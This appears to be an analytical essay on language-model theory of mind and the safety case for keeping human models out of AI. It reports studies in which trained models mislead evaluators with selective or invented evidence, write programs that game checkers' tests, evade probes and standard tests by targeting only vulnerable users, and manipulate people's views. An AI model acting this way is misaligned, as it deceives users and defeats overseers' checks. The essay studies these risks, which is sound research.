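When a model passes a test about beliefs and then acts as if it knew nothing about its partner, there are three broad explanations. It may lack part of the ability, so that it works out the partner's belief wrongly or not at all. It may have the ability but not call on it unless something prompts it to. Or it may work out the partner's belief correctly without this influencing its choice of action. Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

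| Explanation | Asked about the partner | Nudged to consider the partner | Given the partner's actual belief or next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is missing | Answers wrongly | Still acts badly | Acts well |
| It is present but not called on | Answers correctly | Acts well | Acts well |
| It is not connected to action | Answers correctly | Still acts badly | Still acts badly |

Real results are messier than this, because a nudge can give away information and a model may also have trouble with the task itself.

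The clearest case of a missing ability is GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. It estimated its opponent's expectations badly but chose well when it had the correct estimate. The more capable models in Ackerman's container game showed the same pattern when they did not write out their reasoning and their own information might be out of date.

o1-preview succeeded in MindGames once it had to choose between asking and disclosing, a format that gave it no information about the target. This is the best evidence that a model can have an ability without using it. The reminders that improved prediction in *SimpleToM* are less clear evidence of the same thing.

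Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, found another sign of unused ability. They had models write the user's next message to see whether it would react to the assistant's answer. When they made word choice more random, up to 22% of the messages were real follow-ups, and further training raised the rate. They conclude that models have a latent awareness of the other side of a conversation. But writing a plausible user reply is still prediction, so the result doesn't show that a model would use this awareness to help anyone.

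The main evidence that a model can know its partner's next move and fail to act on it comes from Llama-3 70B, which often chose the wrong reply even when the prompt included that move. Its trouble with payoffs probably explains part of this. Similar failures occur outside these games. In *BEDA* (2025), one agent has to mislead a burglar in conversation and receives a description of what the burglar believes. Some attempts failed because the agent didn't use that description in what it said.

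The cases that fit a missing connection between representing a partner's belief and acting on it mostly involve older or smaller models, such as Llama-3 and the seven weakest models in Ackerman's game. When researchers have tested stronger models in enough detail to identify the problem, the models have more often failed to work out the partner's belief or not tried to. This pattern is tentative because it rests on a handful of experiments with different tasks.

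The studies of users show that even small language models can act on what they infer about a person. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing the inferred user can change the answer. One possible reason these models differ from the game players is that training had rewarded them for suiting their answers to the person asking, but had never rewarded the game players for choosing Paper. The targeting that Williams's group observed fits this idea, because the reward in that study depended on treating two kinds of user differently.

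However, acting on a trait may be much easier than acting on a belief. Training text often links low income with cheap hotels, so a model can adjust its recommendations by association. Mary's knowledge of the mold is specific to her and to the moment, so the model has to infer it from what she has seen. None of these steering studies changed what a model represents about a user's knowledge of a particular fact. An experiment could do this with the shopping assistant by finding the activity that distinguishes customers who know about the mold from those who don't, switching it, and counting how often the assistant still warns the customer.

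## What the findings mean for keeping models of humans out of AI

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that advanced AI might be safer if it knew less about people. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without knowledge of people, but they didn't call for a ban or consider their arguments decisive.

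Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human model" broadly, to cover what a system learns about people's values from their stated preferences, choices or approval, as well as attempts to imitate how people think. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. Such a program may have no information about the person using it, so a partner model is only one kind of human model, and most of their worries apply to other kinds too.

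### Reasons for caution

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about losing independent checks. Suppose an advanced AI system designs the mass transit for a new city. Its engineers first try it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with convincing arguments. If the system has learned only about transit, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. The engineers can't easily tell, because they check the design with the same human judgment that the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

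The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let g be the share of designs that are good, and f the share of bad designs that pass inspection. If every good design passes, the chance that a design is good, given that it passed, is:

P = g / (g + (1 − g)f)

If half of the designs are good, and the engineers approve all of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 91% chance of being good. If the system learns to make bad designs look better, so that 50% of them pass, the engineers approve more designs, but the chance that an approved design is good falls to 67%.

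Avoiding human models wouldn't remove this problem completely, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. Engineers who keep revising a system until they like its designs also select for designs that fool them. But this selection is weaker because it happens only when they revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for their approval while it works.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. An error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving system would probably do less damage than one that reversed the goal of a system built to satisfy human values. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or manipulate the people in charge. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. And if a system's goals depend on what people value, an outsider could threaten those things to control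 it.

Their remaining worries are that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and that it might contain a part that pursues goals of its own. They think modeling humans makes such a part only slightly more likely. Theory of mind tests provide little evidence about reversed goals, threats or suffering, but are more relevant to manipulation and independent checks.

### Difficulties with avoidance

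Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to make a system useful without human models. An explicitly written goal usually leaves out something people care about, so researchers want systems to work out what people mean. A system that only proves theorems avoids this problem, but someone still has to turn its theorems into a better future. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to do some tasks.

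A system may also acquire models of humans that nobody designed. A system that designs public transit can hardly ignore passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers have since trained chatbots on human text. Applying the 2019 proposal strictly would therefore require a different kind of system, because removing one component from a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

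Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, thought that keeping models of humans out of AI would reduce performance too much. Shah argued that people want very few of the behaviors a system could have. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so 20 bits leave about one in a million. The most useful systems will have the most information of this kind, and a system with a lot of it understands people well. Developers could accept less useful systems if the whole world agreed to, or if one developer had an enormous lead. Shah considered such a lead unlikely and concluded that researchers should accept human models and learn to manage them.

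This argument is strongest for general assistants. Shah agrees that some scientific systems need little information about people, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A system can also know a lot about what people want from a bridge without knowing how to deceive them about one. But these kinds of knowledge become harder to separate as the requests a system has to handle become more varied.

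Shah and Garrabrant identified another drawback of the proposal in a 2021 discussion. People can train a system by judging only its results, such as whether a prediction about an experiment came true. They can also judge how it reached those results, which may catch bad reasoning before it causes harm. But a system that learns to satisfy people's judgments of its reasoning also learns a good deal about those people. Strictly avoiding models of humans would therefore rule out much human oversight of a system's reasoning, and Shah was reluctant to give up that oversight.

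Garrabrant saw oversight as a reason to keep models of humans out of AI. With years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to help or manipulate them. If a system isn't supposed to model people, any sign that it does is a warning. Garrabrant considered this a stronger argument than those in the 2019 post.

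Shah expected a system that knew only science to be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable one might want resources, quickly learn about people to get those resources, and then turn on its developers. In that case, keeping models of humans out of the system would just have postponed the problem.

### Three claims about the hazard

The worry that a system will manipulate people or defeat their checks combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

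| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the system holds knowledge that predicts people | Literal tests, such as questions about beliefs or a partner's next move | Whether it uses the knowledge on anyone |
| Use: it uses this knowledge on the person it is dealing with | Functional tests, and experiments that change what a model represents about its user | Whether the use helps or harms that person |
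| Harm: the use works against the person or defeats a check | Comparisons of what people accept with what is true or good for them | How the system managed it |

Whether a model understands beliefs or only associates cues with behavior matters less than usual for the knowledge claim, because a system that can predict which mistakes an inspector will miss is dangerous either way. The difference still affects how well the system would do in an unfamiliar situation, so testing models on altered stories remains useful.

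Functional tests provide evidence that a system uses a model of its partner, but they can't prove it, because a system can score well without such a model. Researchers also need to look inside the system or vary what it knows about its partner.

Neither kind of test can settle the harm claim. If the store pays Mary's shopping assistant for every sale, the assistant's best response is to say nothing to customers who don't know about the mold, and perhaps offer a discount to those who do. This assistant differs from one that warns the right customers only in what it is rewarded for. It needs the same skill, and its regret would be equally low.

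Some harms don't require all three claims to be true. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists invasion of privacy among the risks. A system that infers a user's illness from hints may have invaded her privacy even if it never uses the information.

### Measuring harm directly

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that training can weaken human checks. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. The researchers trained two small models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then had people judge the models' answers. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten to check a computer program. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

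Training made people more likely to approve the answers but barely improved the answers' accuracy. In one version of the reading task, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. If half of all answers were right and people approved every right one, then by the formula above, an approved answer would have a 71% chance of being right before training and a 61% chance after it. The models had learned to choose evidence selectively or invent it, and to write faulty programs that passed the checkers' own tests.

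This supports the worry about checks, but it is weaker evidence for keeping models of humans out of AI. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their checkers tended to rely on a few simple tests. A system that knew nothing about people could also have learned to pass two easy tests and fail the rest. Harder tests would address that problem more directly than removing the system's knowledge of people.

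Their results also suggest that monitoring an AI's models of humans may not be a reliable way to manage them. A probe that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these misleading answers. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough either. When Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models a private space to think, the models mostly wrote justifications for whatever their training had rewarded. All of these were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it fails today.

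In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policies, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read cards with one-sided information. The researchers defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, unlike persuasion by facts and sound arguments. They told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave others only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

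In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained manipulative tactics when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health conversations, however, the openly manipulative instructions did change more people's minds. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will persuade.

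The study didn't measure whether people ended up worse off, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't compare models given different information about each person, so the results address harm but don't show whether it depended on the AI having a model of the person. A follow-up could give the AI a participant's real details, someone else's details or none, then compare the tactics it used and the quality of the participant's decisions.

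### If a model passes the benchmarks

Passing theory-of-mind benchmarks doesn't show that a language model already poses the hazard, because the hazard also depends on the model using what it knows about people. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a model that predicts Rock but doesn't play Paper has knowledge of its opponent that makes no difference to how it plays. A pass is also weaker evidence of the hazard than it might seem, because a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing was always likely to know a lot about people.

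The argument for keeping models of humans out of AI is more persuasive if it claims only that a small change could make an AI's knowledge of people hazardous. A reminder got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use its knowledge of story characters, and a few rounds of training on user approval made a safety-trained model harmful. A prompt, a bug or a careless reward might therefore be enough to make a model use its knowledge of people, much as Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

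Models differ in how close they are to acting on their predictions of others. Llama-3 70B still lost points when the prompt included the opponent's next move. Researchers could measure this by reporting how much prompting or training a model needs before it acts on what it can already predict. That would reveal more about the hazard than another few points on a benchmark. It still wouldn't address Garrabrant's later concern about whether an overseer could tell a helpful use of a human model from a manipulative one.

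### If a model fails to adapt

A bare model's failure to adapt to its partner is little evidence that a product built around it can't pose the hazard, because many of these failures are easy to repair. When o1-preview had to choose between asking questions and disclosing facts, it won most of the persuasion games it had been losing. A company that wanted its model to adapt to customers could build that choice into its software.

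A language model can also influence people without adapting to them individually. It may use general knowledge about people, such as that they tend to trust detailed evidence or that fear makes them act quickly. This knowledge is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. A partner model would add what a particular person believes, wants or fears.

General knowledge of what persuades people can be effective. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.32 percentage points, several times the average gain from giving models personal information. With this method, the small Llama-3.1-8B was at least as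 persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points.

This comparison doesn't perfectly separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the predicting model also read the conversation so far and could have responded to what the person had said. Personal information may also matter more in other settings. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Still, deleting all user profiles would leave most of the persuasive power in Hackenburg's experiments intact.

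Agreeing with users requires even less, because a model only has to notice what someone has just said. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links uncritical agreement to the preference data that developers use in training, and warns that such agreement can reinforce unsafe beliefs.

A better argument for taking failures to adapt as reassurance starts from a psychological theory that Moore and colleagues cite, which holds that people sometimes weigh an argument carefully and sometimes rely on superficial cues. General tactics probably work best on people who rely on cues. Moore and colleagues predict that people would do better than o3 at persuading targets who think carefully, because people can tailor their arguments. A good auditor should think carefully, so a model that can't work out what the auditor believes and wants should have more trouble deceiving them through a long investigation.

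The reassurance is limited, though. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, but wrong answers still misled them more often after the model was trained. The evaluators had only a few minutes, so a more thorough audit might have held up better, although auditors in real companies also work under time limits.

A partner model matters more when a system needs to hide what it is doing. A chatbot that encouraged every user's bad habits would soon fail an ordinary safety test. Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged bad habits only in the few users who rewarded it, so standard tests missed it. General knowledge may be enough to influence people, but a system needs at least some information about its partner to treat a vulnerable user differently from a tester.

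### Help that depends on knowing the user

The strongest argument against removing partner models is that good help often depends on them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return and may want to find an adviser, fill in the forms or learn how taxes work. A good teacher also adjusts an explanation to what the student already knows. Street notes that inferring what people want or know has practical value only if the system can act suitably on it. By that standard, the failures in games and household tasks are bad news for users, even if they reassure people who worry about manipulation.

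Some safety measures depend on the ability to model humans. A language model that infers that a user wants to hurt someone can refuse to explain which chemicals to combine. If it couldn't infer users' intentions, it would have to refuse everyone who asked or help everyone.

Street also describes the risks. A model that can infer what a user understands can skip what they already know, but it can also omit things they wouldn't notice were missing. Someone may want to vote for the candidate who would do most for their community but prefer answers that don't challenge their political biases. A model that can predict which answer will please them is better able to give them that answer instead of one that would help them choose the right candidate. Street called for research on whether models already adapt to what they infer about a user's mind. Later experiments have shown that models adapt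 to apparent traits such as gender, but there is much less evidence on whether they adapt to beliefs.

These benefits don't require every AI system to model its users. Shah, who opposes avoiding human models across the board, would still like developers to favor tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. A program that predicts protein shapes can be separate from an assistant that files tax returns, and only the assistant needs to model what its user is trying to do.

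Kumar and Garrabrant think that developers who do use human models should do so very well. Street's examples show why a poor model of the user can be dangerous even if nobody intends manipulation. In one, a user complains to an assistant about their boss, hoping for help writing a message that asks for clearer instructions. The assistant concludes that the user wants to quit and sends a letter of resignation.
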